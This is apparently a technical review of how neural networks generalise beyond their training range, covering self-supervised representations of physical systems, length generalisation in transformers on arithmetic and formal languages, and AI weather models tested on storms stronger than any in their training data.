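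Contrastive training discards whatever varies at random between the two views of an image. If each view is a random square crop, with sides between half and all of the image's, enlarged to full size, a heart 20 pixels wide appears between 20 and 40 pixels wide. An encoder that recorded this apparent width would represent the two views differently, so training pushes the encoder to discard it. Coarse differences in size can survive, because a 10-pixel heart appears at most 20 pixels wide and a 40-pixel heart at least 40. With a wider range of crops, even these would overlap. When size information is lost, a readout of size becomes less accurate inside the training range as well as outside it.

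Latent prediction rewards information that helps to predict the hidden or future part. Viscosity is a good example. In a fluid with viscosity ν, a simple pattern of swirls with wavenumber k (larger k means finer swirls) fades in proportion to

exp(−νk²t).

For k = 10 and t = 2, the swirls keep 14% of their strength if the viscosity ν is 0.01 and 82% if it is 0.001. An encoder that captures the viscosity from the first frames therefore helps predict the later ones more accurately.

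None of the three objectives determines how the representation continues past the encoder's own data.

### A theory about correlations

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, analyse contrastive and reconstruction objectives together. Contrastive objectives pair two views of the same image, and reconstruction objectives pair a masked image with its original. One member of each pair acts as a label for the other, so a batch of N inputs is a classification problem with N classes. Each batch is a new problem, and Qiang and colleagues suggest that training on many such problems is why the representations transfer to new tasks.

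The members of a pair may also share features that are irrelevant to the later task. If most of the 3s in a batch are red, for example, colour helps to match them. The theory describes this as

x⁺ = F(s, x_label) + ε,

where x_label and x⁺ are the two members of the pair, s is an irrelevant property such as colour or background, and ε is noise. The function F is the same everywhere, but the correlation between s and x_label can change from one setting to another.

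Theorem 3.4 states that if s and x_label are independent in the training batches, and x⁺ determines both apart from the noise, then the model with the lowest loss on those batches also has the best worst-case loss over all settings with the same F. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose a way to choose batches that makes s and x_label nearly independent, and report that it improves results on shifted data.

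The settings in the theorem differ in how often each combination of s and x_label occurs, but every combination has nonzero probability in all of them. The theorem therefore covers a change from mostly red 3s to mostly green ones. It gives no guarantee about extrapolation, such as to a digit larger than any in training.

### Latent and pixel prediction inside the range

The clearest comparison of objectives on physical data comes from Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*. They used simulations of three systems:

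- active matter, in which rod-like particles in a fluid turn chemical energy into motion;
- shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other;
- Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid is heated from below.

For each system, they trained a JEPA to predict the representation of the next few frames and a VideoMAE to fill in missing pixels. They then froze both encoders and trained readouts to predict two physical parameters, such as the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. They also tested two models designed for physics. DISCO infers a rule for how the system evolves from a few frames, and MPP is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the pixels of each frame from the frames before it. The table gives mean squared errors.

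| Model | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA (latent prediction) | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE (reconstruction) | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| MPP (autoregression) | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| DISCO | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

JEPA's error was 28% to 51% below VideoMAE's. On shear flow, a readout trained on JEPA's representation with a tenth of the labels had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.67 for one trained on VideoMAE's with all the labels. The comparison with autoregression is mixed, since the autoregressive model, MPP, beat JEPA on convection. Qu and colleagues trained all of MPP's weights on the labels, which gave it an advantage, but its pretraining had not included these three systems, which put it at a disadvantage.

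JEPA and VideoMAE differ here in more than their objective. The JEPA encoder is a convolutional network, while VideoMAE is a transformer. JEPA also predicts later frames, while VideoMAE fills gaps in the frames it is given, so predicting later frames may have helped as much as working with representations. Qu and colleagues measured how much physical information each representation holds. They describe no range of parameter values held back for testing, so their result concerns interpolation.

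Tan and colleagues found a similar ranking on a swirling two-dimensional fluid. Within the training range of viscosities, from 0.001 to 0.01, a readout of JEPA's representation had an average relative error of 4.1%, compared with 5.9% for a small VideoMAE and 6.0% for an autoencoder, which compresses each frame and rebuilds it.

The choice of readout can greatly change the comparison. Those figures come from readouts with an attention layer, which can weight places and times differently. Tan and colleagues also fitted linear readouts to 16 numbers computed from the end of each simulation. On new flows from the same range, R² was 0.97 for JEPA and 0.92 for VideoMAE. The autoencoder's R² was only 0.14, compared with 0.98 when it used the attention readout. Its linear predictions still ranked the flows nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but they were shifted away from the true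 values.

### Reading a viscosity outside the range

Tan and colleagues then applied the linear readouts to flows with viscosities from 0.00001 to 0.0001, 10 to 100 times below the lowest value in training. All 12,000 training flows lie inside the training range, so the encoders were apparently not trained on flows outside it either.

| Encoder | R² inside the range | R² outside | Typical error outside |
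|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.97 | −11.3 | factor of 11 |
| VideoMAE | 0.92 | −15.9 | factor of 16 |
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | −23.4 | factor of 28 |

The last column converts the reported errors from a logarithmic scale. Guessing 0.001, the nearest value in the training range, for every flow would be wrong by a factor of about 24. JEPA, which is trained by latent prediction, and VideoMAE did somewhat better than this guess, while the autoencoder did worse. None of the three gave a usable estimate.

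The physics accounts for part of the failure. By the formula above, swirls with k = 10 keep 98% of their strength after two units of time at a viscosity of 0.0001, and 99.8% at 0.00001. Only the finest swirls clearly show this tenfold difference in viscosity, so even a good encoder might struggle to tell the two viscosities apart.

Readouts of the flow itself lost much less accuracy. For the swirl's strength at each place, R² fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 with JEPA and from 0.96 to 0.88 with the autoencoder. On a second system, damped waves on a square surface, it fell from 0.88 to 0.86 with JEPA and from 0.83 to 0.73 with the autoencoder. Most local values probably stay within the training range even when the viscosity doesn't. Schott and colleagues found the same with images, where an unfamiliar size hardly affected predictions of position.

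### Forecasting outside the range

A representation that holds the right information can still be hard to use for forecasting. Tan and colleagues trained models to predict how a representation changes over time, gave them the true physical parameters, and fed their predictions back in as input. For the waves, training covered speeds from 100 to 500 and damping from 0 to 50, and the tests outside that range went up to a speed of 550 and damping of 60. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the true field.

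| Model | Fluid, inside | Fluid, outside | Waves, inside | Waves, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with its own forecaster | 5.9 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 61.0 |
| JEPA with a standard forecaster | 8.6 | 49.1 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| JEPA with a straightened path | 4.0 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
| The same with a structured forecaster | 3.4 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 15.7 |

With a standard forecaster, JEPA did slightly worse than the autoencoder inside the training range on both systems. Outside that range, JEPA did better on the waves and about the same on the fluid. Most of the improvement came from two additions.

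From one step of a simulation to the next, the fluid's physical state changed direction by 31 degrees on average, but JEPA's representation of it changed by 61 degrees. The first addition is a small extra network that adjusts the representation so that its changes in direction match those of the physical state.

The structured forecaster limits how the viscosity can enter the calculation. The true equation for the swirl ω in a fluid moving with velocity u is

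∂ω/∂t = −(u·∇)ω + ν∇²ω,

in which ν only multiplies one term. The forecaster copies this form for the representation q:

dq/dt = C(q) + r(ν)·D(q),

where C and D are trained networks and r(ν) is the rescaled viscosity. A standard forecaster can combine the viscosity with the state in any way that fits the training data. The structured one has to scale a single learned component, which on the waves halved the error outside the range. This is the approach that Xu and colleagues recommend, with part of the calculation built in so that less is left to extrapolate. Here it relies on knowing how the parameter enters the equation.

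The complete model had the lowest errors on all five systems that Tan and colleagues tested outside the training range, but the size of its lead depended on how hard the test was. In one system, a coefficient ran from 0 to 1 in training and from 1.07 to 1.76 in testing. The model's error rose only from 0.74% to 0.84%, compared with 3.8% for the best competing model. In the wave system, the test speeds went past the edge of the training range by only an eighth of its width. In another fluid system, 900 of the 1,410 tests with new viscosities used values between those in training. On the swirling fluid, where the viscosity fell by a factor of 10 to 100, the model's error grew about eightfold and was only a tenth lower than the best competitor's (32.0%). Tan and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own method, so an independent repetition would carry more weight.

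Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, found a similar gap between reading and forecasting in simulated robot tasks. They trained an encoder to make object positions easy to read from its representation. This worked, but it hardly improved forecasts or the robot's success rate. They then trained a single predictor on both the video and the simulator's record of the objects to forecast the future of both from either one. When they froze the video encoder and fitted a fresh predictor, the relative forecasting error was 0.104, compared with 0.361 for ordinary latent prediction. The robot's success rate rose from 53.6% to 78.2%. They did not test extrapolation, but their result is a reason not to judge a representation by readout scores alone.

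### Transfer to new equations

A new equation is a harder change than a new coefficient. In *RD-JEPA*, Si and Yan (2026) studied reaction–diffusion systems, in which substances react at each point and spread to neighbouring points, forming spots, spirals and waves. They trained one JEPA on 1,000 simulations of each of five such systems, without giving it any information about the equations. They then froze the encoder and adapted the rest of the model to three systems with different reactions, using one, five or ten complete simulations of each. The model had to predict the next five frames from four.

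The baselines were the same network trained from scratch and five other kinds of network, all trained on the same few simulations. The table gives errors as percentages of the size of the true field.

| New system | Simulations for adaptation | RD-JEPA | Same network from scratch | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda–Omega | 1 | 12.2 | 23.4 | 19.2 |
| Lambda–Omega | 10 | 8.4 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
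| Barkley | 1 | 10.5 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| Barkley | 10 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Oregonator | 1 | 11.4 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Oregonator | 10 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 13.4 |

Pretraining roughly halved the error compared with training the same network from scratch. The advantage also held when the Barkley system had different conditions at the edges of the domain, although every pretraining simulation had edges that wrap around. After adaptation on one simulation with no flow across the edges, the pretrained network had an error of 10.8%, compared with 30.9% for a Fourier neural operator, a standard network for such equations.

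The encoder was not trained on the new systems, but the adapted parts of the model were. The test simulations also used coefficients from the same intervals as the adaptation simulations. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining reduces the number of examples needed for a new equation, but it does not show that the model can make predictions for a new equation without examples.

Si and Yan came closer to testing extrapolation on the five original systems, where a third of the test simulations had coefficients from regions held back from training. After adaptation on five simulations, RD-JEPA's error was 6.6% on familiar coefficients and 6.9% on new ones. The Fourier neural operator, which had no pretraining, had errors of 20.0% and 19.8%. Since even this ordinary network did just as well on the new coefficients, they can't have been much harder, so this test provides little evidence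 about extrapolation.

The design also can't show that latent prediction caused the benefit. RD-JEPA had learned from 5,000 extra simulations that the competing models were not trained on. Si and Yan did not pretrain a reconstruction or contrastive model on those simulations, a comparison they describe as a natural next step. All the results also come from a single pretraining run.

### Supplying a parameter or inferring it from video

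Tan and colleagues gave the forecaster the true viscosity or wave speed. Outside a simulator, such parameters are often unknown and invisible. A full bottle can look the same as an empty one but move differently when pushed. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) lets a model infer these properties from a short video of the objects in motion.

Luo and colleagues' model predicts the representation of the next frame from recent frames and a robot's planned action, using DINOv2 as a frozen encoder. A second network takes 12 frames of exploratory movements and the actions that caused them, and compresses them into a 64-number descriptor. During training, these 12 frames and the frames to predict come from different recordings with the same physical properties. The descriptor can therefore improve the prediction only by capturing what the recordings have in common, and they don't have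 to give the model those properties.

One test used a simulated arm with two joints, whose damping (resistance to movement) varied. Luo and colleagues compared their model with the same predictor without a descriptor, and with a version that received the true damping values. These are the results for new damping values under the ordinary test conditions:

| Information about damping | Overlap of predicted and true arm | Planning tasks completed |
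|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 52.0% |
| Inferred from a clip | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| True values | 59.3% | 86.7% |

They then set the first joint's damping below and above its training interval while keeping the second joint's fixed, and the ranking of the two models reversed. The model with the true values became much less accurate on both sides of the interval and produced blurry images, while the model with the descriptor deteriorated less. All the training videos came from inside the interval, so this is the confined case, except that the descriptor model received one unlabelled clip from each test arm.

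Luo and colleagues think their model was more robust because it learned patterns of movement instead of relying too closely on exact numbers. A more specific explanation is that the clip changes less than the damping value does. Heavy damping can at most hold the arm still, and even with no damping, the arm's weight and motors limit how freely it moves. A clip from outside the interval may therefore look much like one from near its edge, so the representation would place its descriptor close to a familiar one. This would work here because arms with similar movements need similar predictions. Measuring where the descriptors of these arms fall would test the explanation. In a different task, pushing a T-shaped block, the descriptors were similar for nearby centres of mass and opposing for distant ones.

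The sweep covers one parameter of one simulated arm, and Luo and colleagues were again testing their own method. The result also doesn't show that models in general do better without the true parameter. Tan and colleagues' structured forecaster received the true parameters too, and it extrapolated better than a standard forecaster with the same information. It could use them only to scale a learned component, whereas the arm model could combine the damping values with its other inputs in any way that fitted the training interval.

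## Experiments with longer sequences and larger numbers

Neural networks process text, program code and written numbers as sequences, and sequence length is a factor of variation. If no training sequence had more than 50 items, a sequence of 150 is outside the training range even if every item in it appeared in training. Researchers call correct performance on such sequences length generalisation.

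Most recent work on failure beyond the training range concerns transformers. A transformer turns each token, such as a word or a digit, into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the list at every position with a weighted average of the lists at that position and earlier ones. An MLP then processes the result. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so most transformers also receive a code for each token's position. If a sequence is longer than any in training, the codes for its extra positions are new to the network.

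Attention also changes with length when the codes cause no trouble. Suppose one token matters, and its score is 5 higher than the score of every other token. In a sequence of n tokens its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 75% for 50 tokens, 50% for 150 and 13% for 1,000. The signal fades although nothing about the important token has changed. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) counter this by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the sequence length.

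### Adding longer numbers

A transformer that reads numbers digit by digit can fail on numbers longer than those it was trained on, even though every digit is familiar. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers. None of them could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60-digit numbers, but beyond a certain amount, more training examples made little difference.

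One difficulty with addition is the order of the digits. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. If every number is written with its units digit first, each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, find this reversed order much easier to extend to longer numbers than the usual one.

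Even when the digits are reversed, the network still has to find the ones it needs to add. If both numbers have n digits, each digit of the answer comes n + 1 tokens after the matching digit in the second number and 2n + 2 tokens after the matching digit in the first. These distances are 17 and 34 for 16-digit numbers, but 101 and 202 for 100-digit numbers, and no training example required looking back that far.

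Position codes deal with this in different ways.

| Code | How it works | Past the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Each position has its own trained list of numbers | Training never adjusted the new lists |
| Sinusoidal | Sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from about 6 to 63,000 tokens | Fast waves repeat familiar values, slow ones reach new values |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Rotates the lists that attention compares, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens | Longer distances give new angles |
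| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | Lowers each attention score in proportion to distance | Far tokens lose most of their weight |
| None | Order enters only because each position has access to earlier ones alone | No new codes, but attention spreads over more tokens |
| Digit place (Abacus) | Digits with the same place in their numbers share a code | Partners still share a code, but codes for higher places may be untrained |

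With a penalty of 0.1 per token, for example, a token 101 places back gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of an equally relevant neighbour. This suits ordinary text, where nearby words usually matter most. But when the model adds two 100-digit numbers, it gives almost no weight to the matching digit in the other number unless some of the penalties are much smaller.

Huang and colleagues use a simple remedy for learned absolute codes, starting each training example at a random position. A sequence of 30 tokens might then occupy positions 71 to 100, so every code gets some training and only the length is new at test time. Codes that mark each digit's place match the structure of addition most directly. Lee and colleagues object that such changes are specific to one kind of task and it is unclear how they would transfer to a general language model.

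Another option is to change how the number itself enters the network. A Fourier number embedding represents a whole number n by the pairs

(sin 2πn/10ᵏ, cos 2πn/10ᵏ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The first pair gives the last digit, with 36 degrees for each unit, so adding numbers means adding angles. For 7 + 8, the angles are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which stands for 5, the last digit of 15. This works for numbers of any size. The slower pairs have the same limit as the sines and cosines of Powell and colleagues. If the training numbers stop at 999, the pair with a period of 10,000 covers only a tenth of its circle during training.

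### One periodic task, three architectures

Aguilar and colleagues isolated the position code with a task in which position is the only useful information. The network reads random tokens and has to output the label f(t mod P) at position t, so the labels repeat every P positions. The function f is a fixed random table with 256 possible labels, which makes guessing wrong 99.6% of the time. Training sequences covered four periods, and the test covered the next two.

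The experiments ran the task on a transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and S4D, which process a sequence by updating an internal state at each step. The exact code, (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P), returns to the same point after every period P. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels past the training length, given as a range across four periods from 64 to 512.

| Code | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
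|---|---|---|---|
| Exact period | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sinusoidal | 98.4–99.3 | 98.3–99.0 | 97.9–99.4 |
| Learned absolute | 97.7–99.4 | 96.4–99.5 | 98.4–99.4 |
| Rotary | 90.3–98.5 | – | – |
| Four trainable frequencies | 32.9–66.7 | 66.3–99.6 | 7.4–59.6 |
| None | 98.4–99.5 | 97.9–99.1 | 22.1–82.7 |

The sinusoidal, learned and rotary codes all gave an error of 0.0% within the training length, so that error didn't reveal their failure on longer sequences. The sinusoidal code fails there even though it consists of periodic waves, because its combination of wavelengths doesn't repeat every P tokens. A network can therefore fit four periods by memorising which label goes with which code.

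More repetitions in training made the models less likely to memorise. With 32 periods of 64 tokens, the transformer's error with the rotary code fell to 45.6%, and Mamba's with the sinusoidal code fell to 87.4%. The trainable frequencies succeeded in some runs and not in others. With them, the transformer's mean error was 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1, as would result from one run with 0% error and two with 100%.

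Like the sine and cosine map for plain functions, the exact code needed someone to supply the period. But in one side test with a period of 512, S4D with a small internal state and no added code made no errors within or beyond the training length, so its own updates must have tracked the period. The exact code's highest error rate in any test was 1.9%, for an S4D model that also had a 1.5% error rate within the training length.

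### Which tasks carry over

The periodic task gave similar results in all three architectures because the position code contained the answer. Architecture matters more when a network must compute the answer from the tokens. *Exactness at Inference* cites a large comparison by Delétang and colleagues, who trained 20,910 models and found that the class of architecture predicts success outside the training range. In some cases, no amount of data or training time produced any useful generalisation, even though the models had enough capacity.

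Huang and colleagues describe a similar split on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, still worked on longer strings for nearly all of the languages. Transformers did so for some languages but failed on others that look just as simple.

Their explanation uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, it compares two counts. To check whether brackets are balanced, it checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. These programs work on strings of any length. An extended version can also use periodic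 properties of positions and refer to nearby tokens.

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises in length on every task that has a C-RASP program. The learner observes all correct answers up to length n/2 and picks a transformer that reproduces them while keeping a measure of complexity as low as possible. For these tasks, that measure stays below a fixed limit however long the inputs become, and only finitely many algorithms have a complexity below the limit. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, so once training has passed all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

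This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that data from a limited range doesn't determine the function outside it, because the preference for simple transformers is an added assumption that doesn't come from the data. There is also no guarantee that any particular training length is enough. Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of strings, not a perfect search over all of them.

Experiments supported the predictions. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 of the 17 regular languages for which the researchers had found programs, and failed to generalise on the other four, for which they had proved that no program exists. The researchers chose each network's settings by its performance on lengths up to 100, which made the test a little easier than if they had used only lengths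 up to 50.

Two of the failures are on tasks that can't be solved by comparing counts. One is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and comparing counts doesn't reveal that. The other is to find the most recent symbol that isn't a filler. This depends on the order of the symbols, and a count is the same whether a symbol occurs early or late.

Copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers are also outside the guaranteed class. The proof splits the input in half and bounds how much information about the first half the second half can use. For these transformers, that amount grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because counts take few digits to write down. A count up to 1,000 takes 10 binary digits, whereas copying 1,000 random binary digits requires all 1,000. Strings without repeated symbols are easier to copy, since the network can find the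 current symbol in the original and copy the one after it.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) turned the account into a complete test for regular languages, an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the language's algebraic description. The paper opens with two languages on which transformers perform very differently. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other of strings built from ab and aabb.

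A running total that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b helps explain the difference. In the first language, the block bbaa takes the total through −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. Whenever the total returns to 0, it must have been at −1 exactly twice as often as at −2, and any illegal dip breaks this rule at once. In the second language, both blocks take the total above 0, and counting how often it reaches each value is no longer enough to tell legal strings from illegal ones. For example, the legal string aabbaabb and the illegal string abaababb both reach 1 four times and 2 twice.

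### How long the training sequences must be

A guarantee that holds for "sufficiently long" training sequences would be more useful if we knew what length was sufficient. For transformers with two or more layers, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program to be learned.

The argument uses the fact that a C-RASP program can accept exactly those strings in which the numbers of x's, y's and z's satisfy a given system of equations, such as x·y = z. If the required training length were computable, one could find out whether the system has a whole-number solution by trying all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every system. When the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits throughout, as on real hardware, a bound does exist, but it grows exponentially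 with the size of the program.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, add the number of training strings to the calculation. They study fixed-precision transformers without position codes. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that moves through a series of states and never returns to one it has left. Let C be an upper limit on the number of moves, s the number of symbols in the alphabet and K the maximum length of the training strings. A random string of length K brings the machine to a final state, one that it can no longer leave, with a probability of at least

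a(K) = Pr( Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C ),

where Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. With N training strings, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N·a(K).

With two symbols and C = 15, a(K) is 1/32,768 for strings of length 15 and 0.57 for strings of length 30. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as multiplying the number of strings by about 19,000. Going from 30 to 60 raises a(K) only to nearly 1, so beyond length 30, adding strings helps more than lengthening them. Below length 15, there is no guarantee for any number of strings, which is consistent with what Nogueira and colleagues observed in addition tasks. The proof gives enormous values of C for realistic networks, so the formula describes the trade-off better than it predicts actual lengths. In an experiment on an artificial language, with test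 strings five times as long as the training strings, training on longer strings also gave better results for the same number of tokens.

### Training on a model's own longer solutions

When no labelled long examples are available, a model can generate its own. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 14 million parameters and no position codes on two million reversed additions of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 problems with 17 digits, and they trained it further on those answers together with the old data. They repeated the process with 18 digits, then continued to longer numbers. After enough rounds, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had been given correct answers only for problems of up to 16 digits.

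| Task | Labelled examples up to | Nearly perfect up to |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits |

Each round extends the training range by a small step, so the model never has to extrapolate far. The result is therefore consistent with the proof that addition is outside the guaranteed class, because that proof applies to a model that stops training at one length and must work at all greater lengths. The method is similar to collecting a strip of data just past the training boundary, except that the labels may be wrong.

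Wrong labels accumulated on the harder tasks. In ordinary addition, performance collapsed after a few rounds unless Lee and colleagues filtered out suspicious answers. Wrong answers were often too short because the model had skipped digits or intermediate steps, so the researchers removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

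Multiplication also needed a vote among five models started from different random weights. On problems with 5 by 6 digits, a single model was right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four models agreed on were right. The models evidently made different mistakes, so agreement was a useful sign of correctness. Voting would not have helped the image networks of Schott and colleagues, whose errors were alike. Without any filter, accuracy on 6 by 6 digits was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

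### Writing out the steps

The multiplication model wrote down its partial products before the final answer. Language models often write out intermediate steps too, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. In a single pass, a transformer can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers, however long the problem is. Writing out intermediate results lets it take more steps on longer problems, because each new token takes another pass that can use everything written so far.

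In principle, writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. A transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. If it writes out steps, a transformer with the right weights can imitate any computer program. But the written steps also form a sequence, and the model has trained only on sequences of certain lengths.

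Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that if the alphabet is fixed and the written steps follow a C-RASP program, the problem is in TC⁰. On problems outside TC⁰, the idealised learner will fail at some length beyond its training range. They expect the same of transformers with rotary codes or distance penalties, because C-RASP can also express those transformers.

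Two changes to the format overcome this. The first gives every item in the input its own signpost, so that the model can refer to the item by name instead of by distance. Larger problems need more signposts. The second logs each change in a memory cell's value instead of the value itself. If a cell starts at 0 and the log reads "0 to 1", "1 to 0", "0 to 1", there are two upward changes and one downward, so the cell now holds 1. The model needs only to count the changes and doesn't have to find the last entry. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both format changes, the idealised learner can extend any computation to greater lengths, using a number of written tokens proportional to the running time plus the length of the input.

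They tested this by training transformers with 25 million parameters on lengths up to 30. On parity, a format based on changes worked up to length 60, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed. On tracking five objects through repeated rearrangements, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. Putting signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the longer problems.

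A limit on one pass through a transformer therefore doesn't limit a system that writes out its steps, especially if a program can check them. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Lee and colleagues point out that for mazes without loops, a program only has to confirm that each move follows a connection, the path never visits a point twice, and the path ends at the goal.

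## Tests in weather, climate, materials and fusion research

Researchers who test networks on addition or parity choose where the training range ends. Weather forecasters can't, because their detailed global data cover only a few decades, and the next storm may be stronger than any in those data. Tests in such fields include shifts that nobody planned, and their results matter in practice, since a missed warning can lead to deaths. They are also harder to interpret than tests with known functions, because no formula gives the right answer and researchers often can't control what data a large model was trained on.

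### Training without the strongest cyclones

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained the FourCastNet model on the rest. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the highest class, from 2018 to 2023.

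The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm grows stronger. In ERA5, Category 5 storms have pressures below roughly 970 hectopascals (hPa), and Category 3 begins at about 988 hPa. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights.

| Training set | What it leaves out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
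|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | a quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | about the same |
| No strong cyclones | every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | such moments in that ocean only | all tested storms there intensify, many to below 970 hPa |
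| None in the North Atlantic | such moments in that ocean only | the same for storms there |

The second row shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure in the third. The difference was large for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the first two groups of networks reached Category 5 pressures. The networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their predicted pressures stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecast.

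When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in that data. They forecast storm tracks and ordinary weather as well as the others did, so the error did not show up in the usual scores. Image networks made a similar error when their predictions of size or position shifted towards the training average.

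Physical inconsistency doesn't explain the failure either. Even the networks trained on the full data broke the balance between wind and pressure that holds near the centre of real cyclones, yet they forecast the storms' strength much better.

### Strong storms in other regions

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without strong storms there did about as well as those trained on the full data.

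Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from mid-latitude storms. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their very low pressures often come with only moderate wind. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. The network therefore needs more than examples of low pressure; it needs examples in which pressure, wind and the other variables depend on one another as they do in tropical cyclones.

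For a network trained on Category 5 storms in the Atlantic, such a storm in the Pacific is a new combination of two familiar factors of variation, strength and ocean. Handling it is therefore closer to composition than to extrapolation. The network could still have failed by learning a separate rule for each ocean, because the location can be inferred from the inputs.

In April 2024, a storm over Dubai brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The highest such value there in the training data was 33 mm, yet two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The rainfall was beyond the training range for Dubai but not for the Northern Hemisphere, where the training data contained many similar storms with as much rain or more. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, call learning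 from such distant storms "translocation".

To test this explanation, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the right pattern of wind and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

This is good evidence that GraphCast shares what it learns across regions. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data keep the storms but cap their rain at 30 mm. These false labels teach the model that such storms never bring more. Even a model that could extrapolate before, because it had a general rule linking moisture to rain, would have lost that rule. Sun and colleagues considered retraining GraphCast from scratch without the storms, as they had done with FourCastNet, but the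 cost was too high.

GraphCast also underestimates rain that lies within its training range. The five heaviest comparable storms in the test data brought 90 to 100 mm, and the training data included one with 126 mm, but the five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the reason is smoothing. Squared error penalises a forecast twice for putting a sharp peak of rain in slightly the wrong place, once where the rain is missing and once where it was forecast but didn't fall. Training therefore favours broad, low peaks, so a forecast that is too low is not by itself a sign of failed extrapolation.

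### Record heat, cold and wind

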